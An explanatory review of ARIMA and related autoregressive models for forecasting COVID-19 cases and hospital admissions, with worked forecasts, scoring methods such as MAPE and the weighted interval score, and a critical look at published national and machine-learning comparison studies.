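# ARIMA and autoregressive models for forecasting COVID-19 cases and hospital admissions

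## How an ARIMA model forecasts an epidemic curve, and how forecasts are scored

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models are statistical models that forecast a series of numbers from its own recent values, without modeling what produces them. Businesses and economists have used them for half a century to forecast sales, prices and electricity output. From early 2020, researchers in many countries fitted them to counts of COVID-19 cases, and then to hospital admissions and occupied beds. Simple relatives of ARIMA are still among the stronger entries in the weekly forecasts of US hospital admissions.

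ARIMA models were attractive in the spring of 2020 because they need only past counts and a few seconds of computing. Models of transmission need estimates of how infectious the virus is, how many people can still catch it and how often they meet, and nobody knew those numbers well at the time. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, call models of transmission mechanistic and models such as ARIMA empirical, and note that the empirical ones often excel in direct comparisons.

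### The counts

Incidence is the number of new cases, or of new hospital admissions, in a day or a week. The cumulative total is the sum of all incidence so far, so it never falls unless the data are corrected. Occupancy is the number of patients in hospital beds at one moment. It changes more slowly than admissions because patients stay for days. Each night's figure is the previous night's plus the day's admissions, minus discharges and deaths.

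Reporting delays and revisions distort epidemic data. A case enters the count only after someone has taken a test, a laboratory has processed it and a health department has reported the result, which can take days. Many departments report little at weekends and catch up early the next week, so daily counts rise and fall in a seven-day cycle unrelated to the spread of the virus. As late reports arrive, agencies revise their recent figures, usually upwards. The last few points on the curve, which matter most to an ARIMA forecast, are therefore the least reliable.

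Forecasters remove the weekly saw-tooth by smoothing the daily counts or by using weekly totals. Long's *Analyzing the State of COVID-19* described a public tracking website for 181 countries that showed a 14-day moving average of daily new cases and extended it 14 days ahead with an automatic ARIMA forecast. Smoothing introduces a lag, because a 14-day average that ends today reflects the situation about a week ago. Weekly totals remove the pattern because each one includes every day of the week once.

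### Building the model

The autoregressive part comes first. An AR(p) model predicts this week's count as a weighted sum of the last p counts:

$$y_t = c + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the count in week t, c is a constant, the $\phi$s are weights estimated from past data, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the random error, the part of the count that earlier counts do not explain. The errors should be white noise, meaning they average zero, have a constant spread over time and are uncorrelated with one another.

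In an autoregressive model with a single lag, the forecast h weeks ahead is $\mu + \phi^h (y_T - \mu)$, where $y_T$ is the last count and $\mu$ the long-run mean. The lecture notes *Forecasting with Box-Jenkins Models* derive this by putting each forecast into the equation for the next. When $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1, $\phi^h$ shrinks towards zero as h grows, so the forecast approaches the mean. That suits a stationary series, one whose mean, variance and correlations stay the same through time, but an epidemic curve in the middle of a wave has no fixed mean.

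Forecasters usually handle a series with no stable level by differencing it, which means replacing the counts with the changes between them, $z_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$. For example, a series that climbs by about 40 a week has no stable level, but its weekly changes stay near 40. If the changes still drift, the forecaster differences them again. The number of rounds is d, which rarely exceeds 2. To forecast counts, the forecaster adds the predicted changes to the last observed count. This summing is the "integrated" in ARIMA.

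New COVID-19 cases are the first difference of cumulative cases, so a model with d = 2 on cumulative cases is the same as one with d = 1 on new cases. Their percentage errors, however, differ greatly.

The moving-average part adds the last q forecast errors, each with a weight $\theta$. If last week's forecast was 10 too low and $\theta_1$ is 0.3, this week's forecast goes up by 3. (This has nothing to do with the 14-day moving average that smooths a chart.) With $z_t$ now standing for the series after d rounds of differencing, the whole ARIMA(p,d,q) model is

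$$z_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \phi_i z_{t-i} + \sum_{j=1}^{q} \theta_j \varepsilon_{t-j} + \varepsilon_t$$

The first sum runs over the last p values of the series, and the second over the last q errors. Nau (2014), in *Notes on nonseasonal ARIMA models*, writes the $\theta$ terms with a minus sign, as Box and Jenkins did, while the statistical software R uses a plus sign. The same model can therefore appear in two papers with opposite signs on its $\theta$ terms.

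Several common forecasting methods are special cases of ARIMA. ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant is the random walk, whose forecast is the last observed value. ARIMA(0,1,1) without a constant is simple exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past values in which the weights shrink geometrically with age. The constant and the value of d determine the long-run shape of the forecast, whatever the model's weights are. With one difference and no constant, forecasts level off, according to the textbook section *Non-seasonal ARIMA models*. With one difference and a constant, or with two differences and no constant, they eventually follow a straight line.

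Daily counts need something for the days of the week. Seasonal ARIMA, or SARIMA, adds terms at a lag of one full cycle, m, which is 7 for daily data with a weekly pattern. Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, write it as

$$\Phi(B^m)\,\phi(B)\,(1-B^m)^D(1-B)^d\, y_t = c + \Theta(B^m)\,\theta(B)\,\varepsilon_t$$

where B shifts a series back by one step, the small letters $\phi$ and $\theta$ contain the ordinary weights, and the capitals contain the seasonal ones. The shorthand is (p,d,q)(P,D,Q) with m as a subscript. In a very simple case, (1,0,0)(0,1,0) with m = 7, the forecast for Monday is last Monday's count plus a fraction $\phi$ of the amount by which this Sunday exceeded the Sunday before. A yearly cycle works the same way but needs several years of data, which nobody had for COVID-19 in 2020.

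ARIMAX adds one or more outside series as predictors, for example a term $\beta x_{t-1}$ in which x is reported cases and y is hospital admissions. Ideally, x is a leading indicator, a series that tends to move before y. If cases lead admissions by one week, forecasting admissions three weeks ahead requires case counts that do not exist yet, so the forecaster must predict those too. Gibson and colleagues left outside predictors out of their models because the link between a predictor and the epidemic can change during an outbreak, and because many candidate series, such as estimates of mobility and mask wearing, ended in early 2022.

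### Choosing the orders

The statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins popularised these models in their 1970 textbook, *Time Series Analysis: Forecasting and Control* (fifth edition, 2015). Their procedure is to choose the orders p, d and q, estimate the weights, check the residuals (the errors left after fitting), and repeat with new orders if the check fails.

To pick p and q by hand, a forecaster reads plots of the autocorrelation and partial autocorrelation. The autocorrelation at lag k is the correlation between the series and itself k weeks earlier. The partial autocorrelation at lag k is the part of that correlation that shorter lags do not explain. If the partial autocorrelations stop abruptly after lag k while the autocorrelations fade gradually, Nau sets p = k and q = 0. For the reverse pattern, Nau sets p = 0 and q = k. Nau advises against mixing autoregressive and moving-average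 terms, because they can cancel each other's effects, and expects p + q to be at most 3. Software then estimates the weights, usually by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed data most probable. The residuals, the errors of the fitted model, should look like white noise. A spike in their autocorrelation at lag 1 or 2 means that a term is missing, and autoregressive weights that add up to 0.95 or more suggest another round of differencing.

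All this takes judgement, and nobody was going to do it by hand for 181 countries. Long's website used auto.arima, a function in the R package that Hyndman and Khandakar describe, and Gibson and colleagues used it too, on daily COVID-19 admissions in the US states. The function settles d first, with a statistical test (the KPSS test) whose starting assumption is that the series needs no differencing. It takes differences until the test result is no longer significant. Hyndman and Khandakar want as few rounds as possible, because superfluous ones harm the forecasts and widen the intervals. The function then looks for the p and q with the lowest Akaike information criterion:

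$$\mathrm{AIC} = -2\log L + 2(p+q+P+Q+k)$$

L is the likelihood of the fitted model, and k is 1 if the model has a constant and 0 if not. Each extra weight adds a 2-point penalty, so it improves the score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. Even with p and q no higher than 3, and P and Q no higher than 1, there are 480 candidate models for seasonal data. The function therefore starts with four simple models, keeps the best, and tries up to seventeen close variations on it, repeating this last step until no variation does better.

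The AIC is not valid for comparing models with different d, because differencing changes the data used to compute the likelihood. It also only ranks the candidates, so the best one may still be a poor model. The selected orders describe correlations in one stretch of one series. They have no epidemiological meaning, and a few more weeks of data can change them.

### Logarithms and growth rates

Early in a wave, incidence tends to multiply by a roughly constant factor each week. If weekly counts are 100, 140 and 196, a rise of 40% each time, the changes are 40 and 56, so the differenced series still climbs. The natural logarithms of the counts are 4.605, 4.942 and 5.278, which rise by about 0.336 each week. The change in the logarithm of incidence from one period to the next is the growth rate, so constant growth is a straight line on the log scale. Differencing logged incidence once gives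 the series of growth rates, so an autoregressive model with d = 1 on logs models how this week's growth rate depends on those of recent weeks.

Taking logs also helps because ARIMA models assume errors of constant size, and weekly counts in the tens of thousands vary by far more than counts in the hundreds. On a log scale, the model works with proportional changes instead of absolute ones. Logs rule out negative forecasts too, though zeros need a workaround such as adding 1 to every count.

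Hitchcock shows in *Chapter 9, Part 2*, a set of university lecture slides, that exponentiating a forecast of the logarithm gives the median forecast of the count, which minimises the expected absolute error. The median is lower than the mean because the distribution of counts has a long upper tail, so a forecaster who needs expected bed-days would have to adjust it upward.

### A forecast by hand

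Suppose a hospital region had 100 admissions the week before last and 140 last week, and the fitted model is an ARIMA(1,1,0) with $\phi$ = 0.5 and no constant. The model predicts each change as half of the change before it. The last change was +40, so the next is +20, and the forecast for week 1 is 160. The change after that is +10, which gives 170, then +5, which gives 175. In general, as *Forecasting with Box-Jenkins Models* derives it, the forecast h weeks ahead is

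$$\hat y_{T+h} = y_T + (y_T - y_{T-1})(\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)$$

With $\phi$ = 0.5 the sum in brackets creeps up to 1, so the forecast levels off at 140 + 40 = 180.

On the log scale, the same weights give a steeper path. The last growth rate was 0.336 and the model halves it every week, so the forecasts are 166, 180 and 188, approaching a ceiling of 196. Both versions continue the latest change at a slowing pace, and neither can turn a rise into a fall, so such forecasts keep rising past the peak.

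Incomplete data can lower a forecast by more than the number of missing admissions. If the true count last week in the example was 140 but only 126 admissions had reached the database by forecast day, the last change would look like +26, and the forecast for week 1 would drop from 160 to 139. The 14 missing admissions lower the forecast by 21 because they reduce both the starting level and the apparent trend. The gap grows to 28 by the time the forecast levels off.

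Every point forecast needs a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. An unexpected extra admission in week 1 raises that week's count by 1. In week 2 it raises the count by 1.5, because half of the change persists, then by 1.75, then by 1.875. Hitchcock, in *Chapter 9*, gives the general rule: the error variance h weeks ahead is the variance of one week's error times the sum of the squares of these multipliers. If one week's error has a standard deviation of 10 admissions, the forecast looks like this:

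| Weeks ahead | Forecast | Standard deviation of the error | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 10.0 | 140 to 180 |
| 2 | 170 | 18.0 | 135 to 205 |
| 3 | 175 | 25.1 | 126 to 224 |
| 4 | 177.5 | 31.3 | 116 to 239 |

Each interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. By week 4 the interval ranges from a clear fall to a rise of 70%. Its width would approach a limit for a stationary model, but it grows without bound after differencing.

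ARIMA intervals tend to be too narrow, as the textbook section *Forecasting* points out, because the calculation covers only the random errors. It treats the estimated weights and the chosen orders as exactly right, and it assumes that past patterns will continue. That last assumption is the least safe in an epidemic, because a new variant or a lockdown can change the curve by more than a random error of the usual size.

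### Scoring

Suppose the region's admissions over the four weeks turn out to be 165, 190, 170 and 130. The wave peaked in week 2. The forecasts missed by 5, 20, 5 and 47.5, and the mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of those, 19.4 admissions:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat y_i - y_i|$$

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each absolute error by the actual count before averaging. Here the four percentage errors are 3.0%, 10.5%, 2.9% and 36.5%, and the MAPE is 13.3%.

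MAPE is easy to read, allows comparison between places of different size, and is popular in published COVID-19 studies, but it can mislead. It is undefined when the actual count is zero and erratic when the count is small. It favours forecasts that are too low, because a low forecast can never miss by more than 100% while a high one can miss by any amount. Its worst flaw is that it makes errors look tiny on cumulative totals. If a country has 10,000 cases so far and a forecaster predicts 1,500 new ones where 1,000 occur, the error is 50% on new cases but only 4.5% (500 in 11,000) on the total.

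Unlike those two scores, coverage evaluates the forecast's intervals. It is the share of outcomes that fell inside the interval, and for a 95% interval it should be close to 95%. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting with wastewater data, computes coverage for each date as the proportion of locations whose interval contained the actual value. Coverage alone is easy to game, because very wide intervals contain nearly every outcome.

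The weighted interval score (WIS) charges for both width and misses. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set it out for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a US project that collected forecasts from many teams in one format. For a single interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf 1(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf 1(y>u)$$

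The first term is the width. The other two are penalties, and the $\mathbf 1$ symbols switch them on only when the outcome lies below or above the interval. A miss costs more the surer the forecaster claimed to be: the multiplier is 4 for a 50% interval and 40 for a 95% interval. The WIS combines K such intervals with the absolute error of the median m:

$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\tfrac12|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

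The forecast for week 2 has a median of 170, a 50% interval from 158 to 182 and a 95% interval from 135 to 205. The outcome was 190.

- Median: half of the error of 20 is 10.
- 50% interval: the width is 24 and the penalty is 4 × 8 = 32, so the score is 56. A quarter of that is 14.
- 95% interval: the width is 70 and there is no penalty. Multiplying by 0.025 gives 1.75.

The sum is 25.75, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 10.3 admissions. A rival forecast with the same median and intervals about half as wide (164 to 176 and 152 to 188) would score 12.0, which is worse. If the outcome had been 172, the rival forecast would have scored better, with 2.0 against 3.5. Narrow intervals therefore improve a forecaster's scores overall only if the forecasts are usually accurate.

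A lower weighted interval score (WIS) is better, and the score is in the units of the data. If a forecast gives only a median, the WIS is the absolute error. The score is also proper, so forecasters cannot expect to gain by reporting anything other than what they believe. The Hub asked for a median and eleven intervals, from 10% to 98%, and *EpiFlow* calls the WIS the de facto standard of the field. In November 2026, *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* still used the same eleven levels and weights.

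The WIS reflects a choice about which errors matter. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a quantity such as bed demand, one with a mean of 60 and a broad spread, the other with a mean of 80 and a tighter spread. In their example, 190 patients arrive, far more than either mean. The broad forecast does better on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the exact outcome. The tighter forecast does better on the WIS (87.8 against 103.9) because it was closer. A planner who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under the tighter forecast and 118 under the broad one. The WIS ranking seems right for hospital planning, though Bracher and colleagues note that the logarithmic score may suit cases where a single bad miss has severe consequences.

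A WIS of 10.3 is hard to interpret without another model's score for comparison. The usual reference is the baseline model, which predicts that the next weeks will equal the last observed week and draws its intervals from past week-to-week changes. Its point forecast is the same as that of an ARIMA(0,1,0) random walk. In the example, it would have predicted 140 for all four weeks and missed by 25, 50, 30 and 10, for an MAE of 28.8, compared with 19.4 for the ARIMA(1,1,0). The ARIMA(1,1,0) was more accurate in the first three weeks but much less accurate in the fourth, after the peak.

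Relative WIS is a model's WIS divided by the baseline's, so a value below 1 means the model beat the baseline. Teams skip some weeks and places, and a plain ratio of averages would favor teams that skipped the hard ones. To put all teams on the same scale, evaluators compute the ratio of mean scores for each pair of models, using only the forecasts both made. They then take the geometric mean of all the ratios involving a given model and divide it by the baseline's geometric mean. *EpiFlow* uses ARIMA itself as the baseline, so a relative WIS of 0.9 there is not equivalent to 0.9 against the last-value baseline.

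Averaging also gives some forecasts more weight than others. MAE and WIS are both in raw counts, which Gibson and colleagues observe gives the most weight to periods with the highest values. States with higher counts also get more weight. A 10% error in a state with 2,000 weekly admissions adds 200 to the total error, while a 10% error in a state with 50 adds 5. A model can therefore score better than the baseline overall but worse in most states and in most weeks of the year. Longer horizons also get more weight because errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead, which is one reason Bracher and colleagues suggest also looking at the scores separately by horizon. Scoring the logarithms of forecasts and outcomes would give equal weight to equal proportional errors.

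## National ARIMA studies from 2020 on and the errors they reported

Epidemiologists had used ARIMA models on infectious diseases for years before COVID-19. *Testing the Accuracy of the ARIMA Models* (Ilie, Ciobica and Doroftei, 2020) lists studies of SARS, malaria, tuberculosis and influenza, the earliest from 2005. The software already existed, and Johns Hopkins University published daily case counts that anyone could download.

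### The first forecasts

Benvenuto, Giovanetti and colleagues published *Application of the ARIMA model on the COVID-2019 epidemic dataset*, one of the first such papers, on 26 February 2020. They used 22 daily values, from 20 January to 10 February, to forecast the next two days. They chose an ARIMA(1,0,4) for the running total, which they call prevalence, and an ARIMA(1,0,3) for daily new cases. Their summary table lists other orders, so it is unclear exactly which models they fitted. A model with d = 0 assumes a stable mean, but a running total only rises. The ARIMA(1,0,4) also has five weights, which is a lot to estimate from 22 values.

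For 11 February, the two models forecast a total of 43,600 cases, with a 95% interval of 42,348 to 44,852 (±3%), and 2,071 new cases, with an interval of 1,305 to 2,836 (±37%). Their forecasts for 12 February were inconsistent, with the forecast totals implying 1,552 new cases and the incidence model giving 2,418.

Benvenuto and colleagues reported no error measure, but they warned that their forecasts depended on how the authorities defined a case. On 13 February the Chinese province of Hubei, where most of the patients were, reported nearly 15,000 new cases because it had started counting people whom doctors had diagnosed without a positive laboratory test.

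Singh, Rani and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction of the COVID-19 Pandemic for the Top 15 Affected Countries*, covered fifteen countries by 13 May. Two weeks later Duan and Zhang (2020), in *ARIMA modelling and forecasting of irregularly patterned COVID-19 outbreaks*, added seven-day forecasts for Japan and South Korea. *Estimating COVID-19 cases in Makkah region of Saudi Arabia* describes an early forecast by Perone, who later forecast Italian hospital patients. Perone expected Italy's total to level off in May 2020 at around 200,000, possibly the final size of the epidemic. The total did flatten that summer, a little above that level, but it rose again in the autumn. Ahmad, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating data-driven methods for short-term forecasts of cumulative SARS-CoV2 cases*, put it at 2.56 million by 1 February 2021.

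Tandon, Ranjan and colleagues (2020), in *Coronavirus (COVID-19)*, fitted an ARIMA(2,2,2) to India's running total of cases from 22 January to 13 April 2020, when it reached 10,453, and forecast the next 20 days. They chose it over six simpler methods because it had the lowest MAPE, 4.1%. They wrote that it was also the best on their two other measures, but their table shows that double exponential smoothing, which tracks a level and a trend, did better on both. A straight trend line had a MAPE of 14,845%. India had only three known cases for more than a month, so a line that missed by a few hundred cases in those weeks was wrong by thousands of percent.

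Tandon and colleagues forecast that India would have 30,990 cases in total by 3 May 2020, with a 95% interval from 24,252 to 37,728. The actual total passed 40,000 that day, above the top of the interval. They describe the growth as exponential, but from 20 April their forecast rises in a straight line by about 1,044 cases a day, as expected after differencing the data twice. They also expected new cases to start falling in about 20 days if the authorities took stringent measures. India reported 26,506 new cases on 10 July.

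In *Forecasting the Spreading of COVID-19 across Nine Countries*, Ilie, Cojocariu and colleagues (2020) fitted ARIMA models to cumulative case counts from 10 March to 10 July and forecast 14 days ahead. They covered six countries in central and eastern Europe plus the United States, Brazil and India. The MAPEs ranged from 1.4% for Romania to 4.7% for Ukraine. For India, the best of the ARIMA models they tried was ARIMA(0,2,0), which has no autoregressive or moving-average terms and predicts that every coming day will bring as many new cases as the last observed day. Their 14-day forecast of 1,164,886 total cases is therefore the latest total, 793,802, plus 14 times the last daily count, 26,506.

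The Romanian study that followed in October gives the most detail to check. Ilie and colleagues split the data for March to August 2020 by month, fitted a new model to each month's running total, and forecast the first 14 days of the next month. They ran each model in both Statgraphics and SPSS with the same ARIMA orders. For March, the MAPE was 9.3% in Statgraphics and 57.5% in SPSS.

By July, Statgraphics and SPSS looked equally good, with MAPEs of 0.24% and 0.31% for an ARIMA(3,1,3). For 14 August, Statgraphics forecast a total of 75,717 cases and SPSS forecast 67,467. Romania had 50,886 cases at the end of July and averaged 1,181 new ones a day in August, so the total on 14 August was about 67,400, almost exactly the SPSS forecast. The Statgraphics forecast was 12% too high for total cases and 50% too high for new cases since the end of July (24,831 against about 16,500). Even the lower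 end of its 95% interval, 71,340, was too high.

A reader could not tell from the July errors which forecast to believe. The model had six weights, and the month had 31 days. SPSS estimated the first autoregressive weight at 0.27 with a standard error of 20, so the data hardly determined it.

### What a running total does to an error

If a country has recorded 1,000,000 cases and a model forecasts 75,000 more for the next week but only 50,000 occur, the error is 50% of the new cases but only 2.4% of the cumulative total.

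Percentage errors on cumulative cases can make a poor forecast look accurate. Suppose a country starts the week with 1 million cases and records 50,000 more. A forecast of no new cases would be wrong by 100% on incidence but by only 4.8% on the cumulative total. If the country had started with 10 million cases, the same forecast would be wrong by 0.5% on the total, and a forecast that missed by 25,000 cases would be wrong by 0.25%. Hospitals have to deal with the 50,000 new cases, while most of the older cases have recovered.

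For a forecast one day ahead, the errors in total cases and new cases are the same number of people, because yesterday's total is known and only today's new cases are uncertain. The table converts the Romanian results on this basis, using the Statgraphics errors of Ilie and colleagues and their average daily incidence for each month.

| Month (2020) | Model | Mean absolute error, cases | Reported MAPE on the total | Average new cases a day | Error as a share of average new cases |
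|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | (1,2,1) | 21.8 | 9.32% | 75 | 29% |
| April | (3,2,2) | 62.5 | 0.98% | 337 | 19% |
| May | (3,1,3) | 35.5 | 0.23% | 223 | 16% |
| June | (3,2,2) | 36.8 | 0.16% | 261 | 14% |
| July | (3,1,3) | 87.2 | 0.24% | 786 | 11% |
| August | (2,2,2) | 113.3 | 0.16% | 1,181 | 10% |

From March to August, the reported MAPE fell by a factor of 57, while the error in number of cases grew fivefold. Relative to new cases, the error fell by a factor of three. An error of 10% one day ahead is decent, but it is sixty times the reported MAPE.

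### The 187-country study

Ahmad and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. They used running totals for 187 countries up to 1 February 2021 and let software choose the orders for each, with the KPSS test for d and a version of the AIC for p and q. Starting on the 45th day after a country's first case, they fitted the models to the data so far and forecast the next 28 days. They repeated this with one more day of data each time until the series ended, a procedure few national studies used. Every error was therefore measured on days after the data used to fit the model, and the forecast dates cover most of the first year.

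They compared ARIMA with exponential smoothing and two random walks. The random walk without drift predicts that the total will stay the same, and the one with drift adds the average daily increase since the first case. The table below gives the MAPEs averaged over all countries. Its last column divides the ARIMA error by that of the random walk without drift.

| Weeks ahead | ARIMA | Exponential smoothing | Random walk with drift | Random walk without drift | ARIMA relative to no drift |
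|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24% | 2.37% | 4.60% | 5.69% | 39% |
| 2 | 3.96% | 4.18% | 7.89% | 9.80% | 40% |
| 3 | 5.78% | 6.06% | 10.84% | 13.38% | 43% |
| 4 | 7.65% | 7.97% | 13.54% | 16.58% | 46% |

ARIMA's one-week error of 2.24% compares with 5.69% for a random walk without drift, which predicts no new cases in any country. The random walk's error is the share of the total that arrived after the forecast date. The last column, which divides the ARIMA error by the random walk's, therefore gives a rough idea of the ARIMA error on incidence, about two-fifths of the new cases at one week and nearly half at four. It is rough because it is a ratio of averages over many countries and dates. Each percentage error also averages over all the days up to the horizon, so the error on the 28th day itself was larger than the four-week figure of 7.65%.

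The countries differed a lot. The average ARIMA error at four weeks was 0.52% in the easiest country and 20% in the hardest.

Ahmad and colleagues found that ARIMA and exponential smoothing clearly beat the random walks, but these are weak baselines. A random walk with drift projects growth at the average rate over the whole epidemic, including the quiet months, so its forecasts rise far too slowly in the middle of a wave. The study did not include the obvious alternative, a forecast that each coming week will bring as many new cases as the most recent week. ARIMA and exponential smoothing performed almost equally well, which is unsurprising because some forms of exponential smoothing are equivalent to ARIMA models.

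They also report that all four methods predicted too many cases, the random walks most of all, but this must be backwards. Their formula subtracts the forecast from the actual value, so a positive result means the forecast was too low. A forecast of no new cases also cannot be too high when the total never falls. The models therefore tended to underestimate the epidemic, which is the more dangerous mistake when planning hospital beds.

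### Errors on data the model has already seen

Most of the small national studies did not test their forecasts on later data. Tandon and colleagues and both papers on Romania calculated the MAPE on the same days they had used to fit the model. This in-sample error is a poor measure of forecast accuracy because the software chose the weights to make it small, and adding weights can nearly always make it smaller. The fitted values also predict only one day ahead, starting from the true count of the day before. The published forecasts ran for 14 or 20 days, over which errors accumulate.

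Gecili, Ziady and Szczesniak (2021), in *Forecasting COVID-19 confirmed cases, deaths and recoveries*, compared their forecasts with the actual totals. They fitted ARIMA and three other models to the running totals for the United States and Italy in April 2020, forecast seven days ahead, and repeated this each week. For 8 April, the ARIMA forecast for the United States was 389,000 cases, with a 90% interval from 356,000 to 422,000. The actual total was 429,000. The next three forecasts were 649,000 (actual 636,000), 837,000 (840,000) and 1,040,000 (1,040,000).

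The last forecast matched the actual total. US incidence had reached a plateau, with 207,000, 204,000 and 200,000 new cases over the three weeks, so a straight-line forecast of the total was appropriate. The only miss came in the first week, when the epidemic was still speeding up. The intervals are also wider than they seem. The last one, from 999,000 to 1,081,000 total cases, allows for anything between 159,000 and 241,000 new cases that week.

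Gecili and colleagues' accuracy table gives ARIMA a MAPE of 6.1% on US cases for the week from 30 April to 6 May. That week had not happened yet when they did the analysis, so the figure can only describe the fit to earlier data. They note that the MAPE improved as data came in, from 10% in the first week to 6.1% in the last. The MAE rose from 787 to 1,506 cases over the same period, so much of the improvement in MAPE is due to the growing case total. The table also reports different MAPEs, 10% and 11.3%, for ARIMA and the Holt method (double exponential smoothing), although both forecast 389,000 cases for 8 April, with intervals that differ by a thousand cases at one end.

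Gecili and colleagues were unusual in checking whether outcomes fell inside their forecast intervals. Tandon and colleagues and Ilie and colleagues reported 95% limits but did not check them against outcomes, and Ahmad and colleagues scored only point forecasts. The Statgraphics forecast for August was wrong, and its interval was too narrow. A MAPE, even one computed on the right days, would measure only the first of these faults.

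### Contests with machine learning

From late 2020 on, many papers compared ARIMA with newer methods. Rahman, Chowdhury and Amrin (2022), in *Accuracy comparison of ARIMA and XGBoost forecasting models*, used 633 days of daily new cases in Bangladesh, from 8 March 2020 to 30 November 2021. XGBoost is a machine-learning program that builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Rahman and colleagues split the series at seven points, each time fitting both models to the data before the split and testing them on the days after it.

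On the data used for fitting, XGBoost had an average MAPE of 3.1%, compared with 13.2% for ARIMA. On the later days, the average MAPE rose to 163% for XGBoost and 133% for ARIMA. Choosing a model by fitted error would have favored XGBoost, which was less accurate than ARIMA on the later days, with an error about fifty times its fitted error.

ARIMA did best in five of the seven tests, but its forecasts were still too inaccurate to be of much use. Its MAPE was 21% in the best test and 549% in the sixth, where every forecast was too high and the average one was more than six times the real count. In the third test every forecast was too low, by 76% on average. In both of these tests the forecasts kept moving in the wrong direction rather than scattering around the real counts. The sixth test alone accounts for more than half of ARIMA's average MAPE.

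Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting of COVID-19 confirmed cases*, compared twenty methods on daily cases in the United States, India, Brazil, Russia and Peru. They held back the last 15 days before 15 September 2020 for one test and the last 30 for another. Ten of the methods were single models, including a neural network (ANN), a model that switches between two autoregressions depending on the last value (SETAR), an ARIMA fitted to a denoised series (WARIMA), an ARIMA with a fractional order of differencing (ARFIMA) and a Bayesian model of trend (BSTS). The table compares the MAPE of ARIMA with that of the single model Chakraborty and colleagues rated best.

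| Country | Test | ARIMA | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 days | 17% | ARIMA, 17% |
| United States | 30 days | 30% | ARFIMA, 15% |
| India | 15 days | 8% | ANN, 7% |
| India | 30 days | 19% | ANN, 6% |
| Brazil | 15 days | 77% | SETAR, 50% |
| Brazil | 30 days | 70% | WARIMA, 38% |
| Russia | 15 days | 5% | BSTS, 3% |
| Russia | 30 days | 10% | SETAR, 4% |
| Peru | 15 days | 50% | WARIMA, 35% |
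| Peru | 30 days | 70% | ARFIMA, 35% |

Chakraborty and colleagues compared twenty forecasting methods in ten short tests on five countries. ARIMA and BSTS each came first once, and no method came first more than twice. In the United States, the best method changed when the test period was extended from 15 days to 30. One neural network, which used the last 16 days of counts, came close to ARIMA there over 15 days but was the worst of all twenty methods over 30. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that no universal method exists. Another possible explanation is that ten short tests are too few to tell twenty methods apart.

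None of the ARIMA models in that comparison had a weekly term, although the data were daily counts. The weekly reporting cycle probably accounts for part of the 77% error in Brazil. SARIMA, or ARIMA fitted to weekly totals, would have been a stronger competing model.

The other ten methods combined models. Five averaged the forecasts of three models each, and five were hybrids. A hybrid fits an ARIMA (or a WARIMA), uses a second model to predict the next residuals from the previous ones, and adds that prediction to the first forecast. The first model is meant to capture the linear part of the series and the second whatever pattern remains. The second model was a neural network in four of the hybrids and a WARIMA in the fifth. One of the hybrids with a neural network had a lower MAPE than ARIMA alone in seven of the ten tests. It cut the 15-day error from 16.9% to 13.2% in the United States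 and from 50% to 35% in Peru. In two of the seven tests the gain was less than 0.2 percentage points, and in Brazil at 15 days and Peru at 30 days the hybrid's error was a few points higher than ARIMA's.

A hybrid can improve on an ARIMA only where the ARIMA's residuals contain a pattern for the second model to learn. If the ARIMA fits well, its residuals are white noise and contain no such pattern.

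Mahmud et al. (2025), in *Hybrid ARIMA-LSTM for COVID-19 forecasting*, provide a good illustration, though not the one in their abstract. They used daily cases, recoveries and deaths in Malaysia from 4 January to 18 September 2021 and kept the last 39 days for testing. Their rival to ARIMA was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network for sequences that learns what to keep from earlier steps and what to drop. They write in the abstract that ARIMA performed poorly, that the LSTM was more accurate and that the hybrid of the two was best. Their own results give a different order:

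| MAPE | ARIMA | LSTM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 6.55% | 8.09% | 6.43% |
| Recoveries | 8.07% | 11.35% | 8.06% |
| Deaths | 14.39% | 42.06% | 15.28% |

The LSTM was the least accurate model for cases, recoveries and deaths. The hybrid was only slightly more accurate than ARIMA on cases and recoveries, and a significance test found no difference between the two models on either series. This fits the theory, because the ARIMA residuals for both series had passed the test for leftover correlation. The residuals for deaths had failed it badly, and the hybrid did significantly better than ARIMA only on deaths. But the test statistic and p-value for deaths correspond to only seven daily errors, and over the full test period the hybrid's MAPE for deaths was worse than ARIMA's.

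The seven days are probably the final week, 12 to 18 September, which Mahmud et al. plotted separately. ARIMA did poorly that week, predicting about 225 deaths every day while the real count ranged from 292 to 592, and forecasting 20,717 cases for a day that had 15,669. The hybrid was closer on both. One week is weak evidence for a general judgment of ARIMA. The paper's discussion also gives the hybrid a MAPE of 10.58% for cases and 2.63% for deaths, neither of which matches the paper's results.

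The model for cases was an unusual ARIMA(7,4,6), with 13 weights and four rounds of differencing, twice the usual maximum. Mahmud et al. report the same root mean squared error (RMSE, an average that gives extra weight to large misses) of 1,603 cases when selecting the orders and in the final comparison. They seem to have selected the model on the test period, and if so, even these errors understate how far off its forecasts would be on new data.

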